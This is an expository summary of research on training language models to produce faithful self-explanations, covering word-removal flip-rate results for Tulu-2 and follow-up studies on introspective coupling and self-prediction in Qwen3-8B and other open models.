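Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to make models' self-explanations more faithful by training on example explanations. Nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, so they constructed approximate ones. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a placeholder and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Each example explanation then named the word with the largest effect, blanked it out, or replaced it with a word that suited the second most likely label.

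They trained two versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples at a time. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter version's explanations flipped its decision in a separate session, before and after training. Each explanation could involve only one word, so the model could not succeed by rewriting the text.

| Form of explanation | Tweets | SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
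| Naming a word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blanking out a word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replacing a word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Training on the correct labels instead of explanations brought little or no improvement, so extra practice at the task doesn't account for the gains. Training the model to name words in tweets also raised its flip rate by 7 points on SNLI and 4 points on news topics, and it improved the other two forms of explanation on tweets, blanking out words and replacing them. Training on those two forms did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

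The rates are low partly because of how the test works. When a text has redundant words, as the toy sentence does, blanking out any one of them may not flip the decision, so even a perfect account of the rule could fail. The constructed examples had the same limitation. For tweets, the replacements flipped the 13-billion-parameter model's decision only 43.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for its own untrained explanations.

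A model trained on such examples might only learn to describe how it behaved before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a given cue, such as a hint at the answer to a multiple-choice question, would change its response. The training answers described the original model, and a penalty discouraged changes to the model's ordinary behaviour, but some occurred anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. When trained without the penalty, the model gave explanations that fitted its original behaviour better than its new behaviour.

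Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity between runs of the model trained with hints. When this changed the model's answer, it tended to change its explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, versus 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty). This suggests that the model came to use some of the same internal steps for answering and explaining. But the question named the cue, so the model never had to find the decisive words itself.

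Evidence conflicts on whether trained models draw on special access to their own workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe, among other things, how particular input tokens influenced an output. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other model was much more capable. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. This improved overall skill in three families of open models, with some transfer to new kinds of question. After testing how well the gains carried over between models, they concluded that the gains need not come from special access. A model can also predict its own answers from general knowledge of which edits tend to change language models' answers.
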